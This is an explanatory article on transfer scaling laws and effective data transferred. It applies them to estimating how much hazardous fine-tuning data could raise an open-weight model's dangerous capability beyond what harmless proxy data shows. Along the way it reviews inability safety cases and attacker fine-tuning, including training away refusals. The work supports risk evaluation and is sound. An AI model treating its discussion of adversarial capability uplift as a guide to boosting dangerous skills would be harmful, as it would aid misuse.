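# Effective data transferred and transfer scaling laws: estimating what real hazardous data would add from what substitute data adds

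## Why dangerous-capability tests rely on substitute data

Transfer scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a machine-learning model gains on one kind of data from earlier training on another kind. Effective data transferred measures that gain as the amount of extra data from the domain of interest that a model without the earlier training would have needed to do equally well. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* to measure how much training on ordinary English text helped a model then learn computer code.

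People who assess dangerous capabilities in AI want to know how much a model could help someone plan, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, including after that person has trained the model further on hazardous material. Assessors often cannot or will not do that training themselves, so they replace the hazardous material (the target data) with harmless material from a neighbouring field (the proxy data). How well results from proxy data predict results from target data depends on how much of what the model learns from one transfers to the other.

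### Training, loss and the learning curve

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large and broad body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. They, or anyone else who has the weights, can then fine-tune it by continuing this process on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. For example, Hernandez and colleagues pretrained models on natural language and fine-tuned them on Python code.

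The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss. For each token in a text the model has not trained on, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next, then average the results over the text. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% on the correct token, and a loss of 1.1 to about 33%. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is also better.

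Loss tends to fall with more data in a regular way. A common description is a power law plus a constant:

L(D) = E + A / D^β

Here D is the amount of training data, A and β are constants that the experimenter fits to measurements, and E is a floor that the loss cannot go below however much data is used, because even a perfect predictor cannot fully predict text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes such a floor, called intrinsic entropy, in its formula for fine-tuning. The rest of the loss, L − E, is the reducible loss. A learning curve plots loss, or a test score, against the amount of data.

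An invented curve with E = 1.0, A = 12.8 and β ≈ 0.30 looks like this:

| Training data (tokens) | Loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Each tenfold increase in data halves the reducible loss. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(L − E) = log A − β log D, so reducible loss plotted against data on logarithmic axes falls on a straight line with slope −0.30. This makes power laws useful for forecasting, because a few runs on small datasets, which need little compute, are enough to fit the line and extend it to larger datasets. Returns also diminish quickly, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens lowers the loss by 0.8, while going from 1 million to 10 million lowers it by only 0.1.

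Even this simple case has three problems. The line is straight only if the experimenter subtracts the correct floor, E, which she can't observe directly and must estimate from the same points. The formula also gives an infinite loss at zero data, which is wrong for a pretrained model, because such a model usually predicts the new material tolerably well before fine-tuning starts. Finally, evaluators normally care about what a model can do, which they measure with a test score, and that score may not follow the same law as the loss.

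### The inability argument and what fine-tuning does to it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear operators, airlines and railways have long used them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for the simplest kind, the inability argument, which is that the system is not capable of the dangerous thing "even absent any safeguards". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), several of whose staff co-wrote the template, credits the idea to Clymer and colleagues, writing earlier in 2024. A control argument is based on the safeguards around a system that might be capable, and a trustworthiness argument is based on the system's own disposition to behave well.

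The template works down from a broad claim to a test result. The developer first picks the least demanding scenarios that would still cause serious harm. In one example, a model helps a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for that ability, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string. Next, the developer measures how the non-expert and the apprentice score on these tasks unaided. If the non-expert using the model still scores below the apprentice, the scenario is of no concern, provided that the tasks are representative and the evaluators elicited the model's full ability.

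Developers have relied heavily on this kind of reasoning. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected that early safety cases would rest on inability but that later ones could not, because capabilities would eventually cross the thresholds. This has now happened in one domain. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time, so it can no longer claim inability for that model in that field.

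Developers still depend on this argument for weaker models and in other domains, though. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that after release only the safety training built into the weights still applies, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Because arguments based on control are so weak for these models, developers have to rely mostly on the claim that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards.

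An inability claim applies only to the weights that were tested, and fine-tuning changes them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an attacker might fine-tune a model. The attacker might train it to stop refusing harmful requests, which doesn't affect a properly made inability argument because the argument never relied on refusals. The attacker might instead train it to be more capable in the dangerous domain, in which case the test result no longer describes the model being used.

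This second kind of training can elicit what the model already knows but does not readily show, or teach it something it does not know. Practice on harmless problems of the same form may be an adequate substitute for hazardous data when the aim is to elicit a skill, but it seems much less likely to teach a fact that appears only in the hazardous data.

Goemans and colleagues treat fine-tuning as part of thorough elicitation, along with giving the model tools and software that lets it act in several steps. They ask evaluators to keep refining all of these until the gains tail off. But they also list a way the argument can fail, which safety cases call a "defeater". A sophisticated attacker, especially a state, may have better training data than the evaluator, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. The evaluator's own fine-tuning is then weaker evidence than it looks. They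 propose setting the capability threshold conservatively enough to allow for the difference, but their safety case template offers no way to work out how much the better data would add.

Developers' own rules take a similar position. OpenAI says its tests should approximate what an adversary could extract, which includes fine-tuning the model "if the weights will be released". It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability and lists enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights among the changes that can require a fresh assessment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was preparing another version of these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, repeats the point about lower bounds and commits the company to recording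 the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might stop holding. An obvious one would be someone else fine-tuning the model on better data. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly argues that a safety case should follow a system through its whole life, whereas much of the AI work has used it to justify a single decision to deploy.

Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, make the most explicit proposal. They want evaluators to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and to treat it as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed model. They leave the size of this margin to overall judgment. Elsewhere the margin is even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 25% for its treatment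 of improvements made after training, noting that the developer mentions a "safety buffer" without explaining how it arrived at one. There is broad agreement that a margin should be added to the measured capability, but very little agreement on how to calculate it.

### Proxy data and proxy tests

Evaluators use substitute data partly because they cannot get the real data. Governments classify it, attackers keep it to themselves, or nobody has collected it yet. Even when evaluators could assemble it, they may choose not to, because both the dataset and a model trained on it would be dangerous.

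OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. Researchers also sometimes withhold data they have used. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, mentions an earlier biosecurity study whose researchers deliberately withheld their fine-tuning dataset. Withholding a dataset offers limited protection because others may be able to rebuild it from public sources, but it still prevents a second evaluator from simply repeating the measurement.

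The word "proxy" can be confusing here because the safety literature mostly uses it for tests rather than training data. Goemans and colleagues use "proxy tasks" to mean concrete exercises that an evaluator can feasibly run and on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability. OpenAI uses the word in the same sense when it says its automated evaluations "measure proxies." An assessment can train a model on proxy data, grade it on proxy tests, or do both. For example, Wallace and colleagues deliberately collected training material from within the dangerous domains, then graded the biology model largely on what they call benign proxy evaluations.

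Poor proxy tests and poor proxy training sets cause different problems. A score on a poor proxy test doesn't track real-world ability, and the evaluator can reduce this problem by finding a more realistic test. A better test doesn't help when the training set is a poor proxy, because even a flawless test would be measuring a model that no serious attacker would have built. A typical assessment may have both problems, and it is hard to tell from a single low score which one caused it.

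### The question, and what the evaluator lacks

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on increasing amounts of proxy data and plots the learning curve. The evaluator wants to use this curve to estimate how much capability an attacker with the same model would gain from a given amount of target data, and what final level of capability the attacker would reach.

Evaluators need to know both how much real hazardous data would add and what the model scores without it. If the danger threshold is a score of 60, a gain of ten points leaves a model that starts at 20 well below the threshold but takes one that starts at 55 past it. The estimate should also state the amount of data, because attackers differ widely in how much they can get. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, but describe only the last as having proprietary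 data. Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary who can collect data in the dangerous domain and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but they don't specify how much data the adversary can collect.

Suppose the invented curve above describes fine-tuning on proxy data, with the loss measured on a suitable test of the dangerous domain, and the evaluator stops at 10,000 tokens with a loss of 1.8. If a token of target data is worth one token of proxy data, an attacker with 10,000 target tokens also reaches 1.8. If it is worth ten, he reaches 1.4, and if it is worth a hundred, 1.2. The evaluator's measurements are identical in all three cases, so she cannot determine from them which case she is in, however careful she is. All three cases also assume that enough proxy data could match any amount of target data. If the hazardous material contains something that the proxy lacks altogether,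 there may be no amount of proxy data that matches it.

The method Hernandez and colleagues used in 2021 to convert one kind of data into another depended on having the target data. Their target was Python code, and they had 22 billion characters of it, 3% of which they set aside for testing. They could train some models on Python alone and others on English first and then Python, and measure how much additional Python the first group needed to match the second. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* likewise fits its formula to losses measured after fine-tuning on the target data.

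Hernandez and colleagues had in mind a developer deciding whether to collect more of some expensive data or train a larger model, who can usually get at least a little of that data. A misuse evaluator often has none, so she cannot draw either of the curves that the 2021 comparison requires. She can draw a curve for proxy data, but the comparison does not use it. She also cannot safely reuse the constants from that work, because Python was the only target tested, and Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear whether other pairs of domains would follow a power law at all. She has to get the missing rate either from a small and tolerably safe sample of target data or from pairs of harmless domains in which someone has measured both sides.

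## Effective data transferred: the 2021 definition and measurement

Loss is an awkward unit for comparing pretraining with extra data. A developer who knows that pretraining lowered a model's loss by 0.1 can't tell from that alone how much data collection it replaced, because returns diminish along a learning curve. Hernandez and colleagues instead held loss and model size fixed and measured the benefit of pretraining in characters of Python.

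### Reading D_T off two learning curves

The fine-tuning data size, D_F, is the amount of Python that goes into fine-tuning. Total effective data, D_E, is the amount of Python that a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss if it trained on nothing else, starting from random weights ("from scratch"). Effective data transferred, D_T, is the difference:

D_T = D_E − D_F

To measure it, an experimenter:

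1. trains a series of models of one size from scratch on larger and larger samples of Python, and plots each model's loss on held-out Python against the size of its sample;
2. pretrains a model of the same size on text, fine-tunes it on D_F characters of Python, and records its loss on the same held-out Python;
3. finds the point on the from-scratch curve with that loss, interpolating between samples where necessary, and reads off the amount of data there, which is D_E;
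4. subtracts D_F.

Suppose the invented curve above came from models trained from scratch. Suppose also that a pretrained model reaches a loss of 1.4 after fine-tuning on 1,000 tokens. On the curve, a model trained from scratch needs 100,000 tokens to reach 1.4. So D_E is 100,000, D_T is 99,000, and the effective data multiplier, (D_F + D_T) / D_F, is 100.

Hernandez and colleagues illustrate the method with a model of 40 million parameters (adjustable weights). They fine-tuned it on 300,000 characters of Python and estimated from the graph that D_T was about 1,000 times D_F, or about 300 million characters.

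D_T is measured against a model trained from scratch, so it depends on how well the experimenter trains that model. A better way to train from scratch on small datasets would lower D_T, even though the pretrained model is no worse. D_T is negative when the fine-tuned model does worse than a from-scratch model trained on the same Python data.

### The experiment

The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and their sizes spanned four orders of magnitude. So did the sizes of the Python datasets. For each combination, Hernandez and colleagues compared three training histories:

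- Python only, from scratch.
- Text first, then Python. The text came from web pages, English Wikipedia and books, and totalled 24 billion characters.
- An equal mix of text and code in other programming languages first, then Python. The code came from a collection of 240 billion characters, mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++.

Every model was trained to its best early-stopping point. A model that makes many passes over a small dataset eventually starts to memorise it, and its loss on held-out data then rises. Early stopping keeps the weights from just before this rise. Without it, the from-scratch models would have a higher loss on small datasets, and D_T would be too large.

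With a fixed amount of Python, the from-scratch models improved with size only up to a point, after which extra parameters brought no benefit. Pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly than they would have with plentiful Python, so the gap between the two widened as the models grew. Fine-tuning also took less compute than training from scratch, not counting the compute used for pretraining, which an attacker who downloads someone else's model can ignore. On the smallest dataset (100,000 tokens), fine-tuning took two to five times fewer passes over the data.

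### The power law

When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula described D_T well:

D_T = k · D_F^a · N^b

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The constants k, a and b come from fitting the formula to the measurements, separately for each kind of pretraining:

| Pretraining data | k | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 0.18 | 0.38 |
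| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The fit covered more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. It has no term for the amount of pretraining data, unlike a competing formula in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*.

Hernandez and colleagues arrived at the formula in two stages, after trying other ways of plotting the data that gave noisier lines. They worked with the fraction of effective data that came from transfer, D_T / (D_F + D_T). For each dataset size they found that this fraction rose with model size along a curve of the form

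D_T / (D_F + D_T) = 1 / (1 + (N*/N)^0.38)

where N* is the model size at which transfer supplies exactly half the effective data. The exponent came out at about 0.38 for every dataset size, so they fixed it there and fitted a second relationship, between N* and D_F. Combining the two gives the power law. This procedure gives each dataset size equal weight and produces a good overall description, but it doesn't force the formula through any particular measurement.

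#### What a and b mean

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" interprets a as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the target, with a smaller value meaning closer. If the pretraining data were Python, a billion characters of it would be worth a billion characters of Python however much fine-tuning followed. D_T would not depend on D_F, so a would be zero. With a more distant source, the model presumably needs to see some Python before it can apply much of what it learned elsewhere, so D_T grows with D_F. The measured values fit this reading, since a is lower when half the pretraining data is code. The measure is also directional, so text could be close to Python without Python being equally close to text.

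The exponent b describes how much more a larger model gains from the same pretraining. It was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining data. Hernandez and colleagues therefore suggest that b depends only on the type of network and the target, and that it reflects how well the network type generalises on that target.

This suggestion can't hold when the source matches the target perfectly. A billion characters of Python in pretraining would be worth a billion characters to a model of any size, which would make b zero too. So b must start to fall from 0.38 at some point as the source gets closer to the target, but two sources are too few to show where. This matters for proxy data, because evaluators choose it to be as close to the target as they safely can.

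Comparing the exponents shows how much more data would raise D_T as much as a larger model does. For text, b is about twice a, so making the model ten times larger raises D_T about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python (factors of 2.4 and 2.3). For the mixture, b is about four times a, so the same increase in model size has the same effect as roughly ten thousand times more Python. These equivalences apply to loss only while data limits the model, because otherwise a larger and a smaller model with the same effective data may reach different losses.

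#### Why the multiplier falls

Dividing the power law by D_F gives the multiplier when D_T is much larger than D_F:

multiplier ≈ D_T / D_F = k · N^b / D_F^(1−a)

Since a is less than 1, the multiplier falls as D_F grows. With text pretraining, ten times more Python increases D_T by a factor of only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F falls to less than a sixth of what it was.

The same arithmetic limits how much an attacker gains from a bigger dataset. As long as nearly all the effective data comes from pretraining, ten times more target data means only about 1.5 times more effective data. On the invented curve above, ten times more data halves the reducible loss for a model trained from scratch, but would reduce it by only about 12% for the pretrained model. If hazardous material behaved like Python, an attacker would gain only modestly from having more data alone at this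 stage, though nobody should assume that it does.

### A worked example

Take the 40-million-parameter model again, with text pretraining and 300,000 characters of Python:

- D_F^a = (3 × 10⁵)^0.18 ≈ 9.68
- N^b = (4 × 10⁷)^0.38 ≈ 774
- D_T ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴ × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 1.42 × 10⁸ characters

The multiplier is then about 475, less than half of the roughly 1,000 that Hernandez and colleagues estimated from their graph for the same model and data.

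Rounding explains little of this difference. The published coefficients have two significant figures, and if the true values all lay at the top of their rounding ranges, the multiplier would rise by about a fifth, to roughly 570. Most of the difference probably comes from comparing one measured point with a formula fitted to all of them. The figure of 1,000 is a rounded estimate of a single horizontal distance on a logarithmic axis, while the formula smooths over many model sizes and dataset sizes. The formula was also fitted to the fraction of effective data that comes from transfer. That fraction is about 99.8% if the multiplier is 475 and 99.9% if it is 1,000, so at this end of the range a tiny difference in the fraction corresponds to a large difference in D_T.

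On the invented curve, a factor-of-two error in effective data would change the reducible loss by only about 20%. But that factor of two was the error at a point within the range of the original experiment, for the same pair of domains the formula was fitted to. The error could be larger outside that range or for other domains.

The formula gives these values for the same model with more fine-tuning data:

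| D_F (characters) | D_T, text | Multiplier, text | D_T, text and code | Multiplier, text and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 | 546 million | 1,800 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 | 680 million | 230 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 | 849 million | 29 |

Replacing half the text with code multiplies D_T by nearly 4 in the top row and by 2.6 in the bottom row. The advantage of the text and code mix shrinks as the amount of real Python increases, because a is smaller for the mix than for text alone.

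This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing proxy data, with Java and C standing in for Python. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated both laws down to almost no fine-tuning data and estimated the benefit of adding the other languages at about a factor of ten. They called this modest and concluded that training on Python was much better than training on other programming languages.

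### Stray Python, and an extrapolation to GPT-3

Web text contains some code, so part of what looked like transfer from English might have been direct learning from Python in the pretraining data. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had been trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their pretraining text, or roughly 70 million characters. If 0.3% of that text was Python, there might have been no transfer at all.

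Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the effect came from stray Python in the pretraining data by adding another 0.3% of Python. If the models had been learning only from 0.3% of stray Python, doubling the amount should have doubled their effective data. Instead, it rose by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the effect was transfer from text.

The conclusion seems right, but the result leaves room for stray Python to have played a bigger role than it might appear. Adding an amount of Python equal to the original effective data raised effective data by 3.5 times that amount, so each added character was worth about 3.5 characters of Python to a model trained from scratch. If stray Python was worth as much per character, it could account for the whole original effect while making up only 0.09% of the text. Most of that effect would still count as transfer, because training on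 text made each character of Python so valuable. But the transfer might depend on the text containing a trace of the target data. Pretraining data for a general-purpose model may well contain traces of hazardous material too, and by this estimate they could matter more than their size suggests.

The second extension of the results is much more speculative. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, did many tasks better after seeing a few examples in its prompt ("few-shot") than after seeing none ("zero-shot"). To see whether the power law could explain this, Hernandez and colleagues applied it to a model of GPT-3's size. The law wrongly gives D_T = 0 when there is no fine-tuning data, so they approximated the zero-shot case with one character of data.

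They estimated that such a model, pretrained on text, would be equivalent to one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. Going from 1 character to 300, about the length of a few short examples, multiplies this by 300^0.18, or 2.8. With the mixture of text and code, the estimate starts at 4.1 billion characters and increases by a factor of 1.7. They had expected the other programming languages to raise effective data by more than this.

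"Scaling Laws for Transfer" notes that the calculation goes two orders of magnitude above the paper's largest models and five below its smallest datasets, and treats text in a prompt as equivalent to text used for fine-tuning. The calculation is best read as a sign that the law doesn't give absurd answers far outside its range. An evaluator can't use it to find how well a model does before fine-tuning, and has to measure that anyway.

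### Where the law stops working

The formula applies only in the low-data regime, which Hernandez and colleagues define as any amount of Python up to 10% of D(N). D(N) is the amount of Python a model of size N needs to get within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. The same dataset can therefore fall within the low-data regime for a large model but outside it for a small one.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" estimates D(N) roughly, as the point at which a model trained on part of the data did nearly as well as one trained on all of it. "Nearly" meant 99% for from-scratch models but 95% for fine-tuned ones, because the fine-tuned results were noisier. The paper describes this as a judgment call.

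Above 10% of D(N), the fit breaks down, more severely for models pretrained on other code than for those pretrained only on text. One likely cause is how D_T is measured. As a learning curve flattens, a small error in loss produces a large error in the estimated amount of data. On the invented curve, a loss error of 0.01 changes the estimate by about 2% at a loss of 2.6 and by about 40% at a loss of 1.1. Hernandez and colleagues also suspect that training settings matter more when data is plentiful, and they had done little tuning.

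#### Ossification

With enough Python, pretraining made the smallest models worse. Above about 100 million characters, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Small pretrained models failed to catch up with those trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, on the idea that pretraining leaves the weights unable to adapt fully. They did not check whether better training settings would have fixed it, and they warned that large models might behave differently.

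Larger models have mostly not shown the same harm:

- *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex models of up to 12 billion parameters, reports no improvement from starting with a pretrained model when fine-tuning on 159 GB of code, although training converged faster. In the terms used here, D_T was close to zero.
- *Code Llama* (2023) compares a pretrained model of 7 billion parameters with an identical one trained from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens, mostly code. The from-scratch model finished with the loss that the pretrained one had reached with 240 billion fewer tokens. This implies a D_T of about 240 billion tokens and a multiplier of 1.9, though some of the benefit came from 80 billion tokens of code in the pretraining data.
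- *Stable Code Technical Report* (2024) removes that complication by counting the code seen in pretraining as part of each model's total. Its pretrained model, with 3 billion parameters, stayed ahead of the from-scratch models throughout.

None of this disproves the 2021 finding, because these models were thousands of times larger and so probably had much less data relative to D(N). There is also newer evidence that heavy pretraining can make later training less effective. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments on training in two stages. In some, a model trained on general text and then on code or mathematics. In others, they enlarged the model after the first stage and continued training it on the same general text. They fitted

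L = A · D₁^(−p) · D₂^(−q + r·log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the first-stage data, D₂ is the second-stage data, and A, p, q, r and E are positive constants. More first-stage data gives the model a better start, through D₁^(−p), but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each further increase in second-stage data helps less.

The formula implies that a lightly pretrained model should eventually overtake a heavily pretrained one. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in models they had enlarged between the two training stages. They could not clearly confirm it because the differences in loss became too small to separate from noise.

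Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a different kind of reversal. They fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They saw no such decline in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Their experiment compares more pretraining with less, so it doesn't show that a model would do better with none.

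An attacker with a large model and little hazardous data would normally be in the low-data regime, where pretraining helps a lot. Ossification is more likely to mislead an evaluator who runs a pilot study on very small models with plenty of proxy data to save money. Those models might gain less from pretraining than a large model would, or even perform worse because of it, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that transfer is weak.

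### How far to trust the coefficients

The from-scratch baseline is the weakest part of the measurement. Hernandez and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work on natural language and tried only a few other learning rates, all for fine-tuning. Each training step used a batch of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens, which is five times the size of their smallest dataset. On small datasets, training ended before the learning rate finished its planned initial rise.

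More recent work suggests that careful tuning helps considerably when data is limited. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, they found something like the wall of 2021, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits memorisation, to about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, and loss kept falling as models grew.

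Their best method, which also combines the predictions of many separately trained models, did as well with 200 million tokens as the standard method would have with 5.17 times as many. If a similar improvement applied to the from-scratch Python models and not to the pretrained ones, D_T would be about a fifth as large. The exponent b would probably fall too, since D_T grew with model size in 2021 partly because the from-scratch models had stopped improving. The agreement between the two estimates of b doesn't rule this out, since both rely on the same from-scratch models.

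Batch size also matters. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on repeated passes over a pool of 1 billion tokens and got the best results with about 262,000 tokens per batch, half the size used in 2021. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this batch size gave a loss of 2.977, compared with 3.124 for a batch eight times larger.

But better tuning could also improve the pretrained models. When Kim and colleagues used their methods to continue training a pretrained model on mathematical text, 4 billion tokens gave better results than 73 billion had with the default settings. Better tuning could therefore raise or lower D_T. The 2021 coefficients depend on how Hernandez and colleagues trained their models, as well as on the properties of English and Python.

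There is a further obstacle to using the law for forecasting. D_T is an amount of data, and turning it back into a loss requires a formula for from-scratch training on the target. Hernandez and colleagues proposed borrowing one that Kaplan and others had fitted to text models in 2020, with D_T in place of the dataset size:

L ≈ [ (N_c/N)^(p/q) + D_c/D_T ]^q

Here p and q are the exponents for model size and data in from-scratch training, separate from the pair above, and N_c and D_c are constants. The first term dominates when the model is too small and the second when data is too scarce. But the 2020 formula fitted the 2021 paper's from-scratch Python results too poorly to build on, so the researchers never had a working equation for loss in terms of D_F and N. They thought more careful tuning would have produced one.

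The most serious limitation for estimating misuse is that Python was the only target. Hernandez and colleagues argue that English and Python are different enough for the results to be informative about other distant pairs, but acknowledge that some pairs, such as English and mathematics, may be further apart. Later researchers have fitted the same law to other languages, but in 2021 there were only two values of k and two of a, all for one target, so nobody could predict the coefficients for a new target from a description of it.

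"Scaling Laws for Transfer" suggests a quick way to measure a new case by fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the available data, then varying the model's size on the full dataset. A developer with some target data could do this with an afternoon of planning and a few short runs. An evaluator with only proxy data could use the same method, but it would measure how pretraining transfers to the proxy.

Every experiment also trained the model to predict the next token of ordinary files. None used supervised examples that pair a task with its correct answer, or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their findings extend to either method. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on worked answers to biology questions, or rewards it for solving hacking exercises, would have no measured values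 of k, a or b to start from, even if the subject were as well studied as Python.

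## The transfer gap: a second formula and the exchange rate it implies

The 2021 power law has no term for the amount of pretraining data, so it can't tell anyone what more of that data would be worth. An evaluator needs to know this about proxy data, which she can usually increase at will. A formula that does include the earlier data came later the same year from research on images. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, trained image-recognition networks first on computer-generated pictures and then on photographs. With a floor included, their formula is

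L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the floor on the loss. The part in brackets is the coefficient of an ordinary learning curve in f. More pretraining lowers this coefficient, but never below G, the transfer gap. If G is zero, enough pretraining brings the loss down to the floor with hardly any fine-tuning data. If G is large, only more fine-tuning data can remove some of the loss, however much pretraining data is used.

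### Where the form comes from

Mikami and colleagues began with a small experiment. They pretrained a standard network, ResNet-50, on synthetic images and fine-tuned it on varying amounts of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On logarithmic axes, the error fell along a straight line as they added photographs, whatever the number of synthetic images. As they added synthetic images, the error fell and then levelled off. They turned these observations into three requirements:

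- With unlimited fine-tuning data, the loss reaches the floor, however much or little pretraining came before.
- With unlimited pretraining data, the loss settles at a constant for each amount of fine-tuning data.
- With no pretraining, the loss follows the usual power law, B · f^(−β) + E.

The first and third together suggest that pretraining changes only the coefficient B. The second means B must level off as p grows, and A · p^(−α) + G is a simple expression that does so. Other expressions would meet the same requirements, so this form is an informed guess rather than a derivation.

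Earlier theoretical work had mostly produced additive bounds, such as A · p^(−1/2) + B · f^(−1/2). Mikami and colleagues attribute the difference to which weights fine-tuning can change. The additive bounds assume that part of the pretrained network stays frozen during fine-tuning, so any error in that part remains. When fine-tuning can change every weight, pretraining only provides a starting point, and enough fine-tuning data can correct a bad one.

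They also proved an upper bound with the multiplicative form, though for a much simpler case, a two-layer network with a penalty that keeps its weights close to their pretrained values. In this theorem, widening the network can make the constant corresponding to G as small as desired, even if the two tasks differ. The theorem therefore supports multiplying the two effects but gives little reason to read G as a distance between domains.

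### Synthetic images and photographs

For the main experiments, Mikami and colleagues rendered scenes of everyday and industrial objects in a room. They pretrained networks on four tasks, such as detecting objects or estimating the orientation of surfaces, using 1,000 to 64,000 images. They then fine-tuned on 1% of each of three photographic datasets. With the fine-tuning data fixed, the formula reduces to a power law in p plus a constant, which fitted most combinations of tasks well. The fit held when they extended two of these combinations to 1.28 million synthetic images.

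The gap was smaller for larger networks and, in most cases, for networks pretrained on more varied images, with several objects per scene or with random lighting and backgrounds. But giving the objects realistic surface textures made the gap larger. The researchers suspect that the networks learned to identify objects by texture, a shortcut that helped less with photographs. Choosing proxy data because it seems to resemble the target closely could likewise lead to a larger gap.

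The full formula fitted closely in a test on one pair of tasks using 2% to 64% of ImageNet, with α = 0.544, β = 0.322, A = 41.8 and G = 20.0. If p counts images, as it does elsewhere in the paper, going from 1,000 to 64,000 synthetic images lowers the coefficient by only about 4%, because the transfer gap already makes up nearly all of it at 1,000 images.

### Five kinds of text and one language model

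*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI, applied the formula to a language model. Barnett used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Pythia's developers released copies saved at many points during pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned 15 of these checkpoints on datasets of ten sizes from each of five sources, for a total of 750 runs. Each run continued until the loss on held-out data stopped improving.

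The sources were a fictional encyclopedia, in which GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies of characters from a simulated world; mathematics papers and a statistics textbook, both newer than the Pile; emails from the energy company Enron, which the Pile contains; and the genome of a house cat. The fitted constants were:

| Fine-tuning data | A | G | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 2.570 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
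| Mathematics papers | 318.0 | 0.166 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 1.305 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| House cat genome | 43.6 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 |

#### Units

The paper describes p sometimes as training steps and sometimes as tokens. Its list of runs gives tokens, from 537 million to 299 billion, which is 256 to 143,000 steps at about 2.1 million tokens per step. The constants only make sense if p is in steps. For the encyclopedia, A · p^(−α) is 1.84 at 1,000 steps, which is comparable to G. If p were in tokens, the term would be 0.00004 at the same checkpoint, and pretraining would have no visible effect on the loss, when it had a large one.

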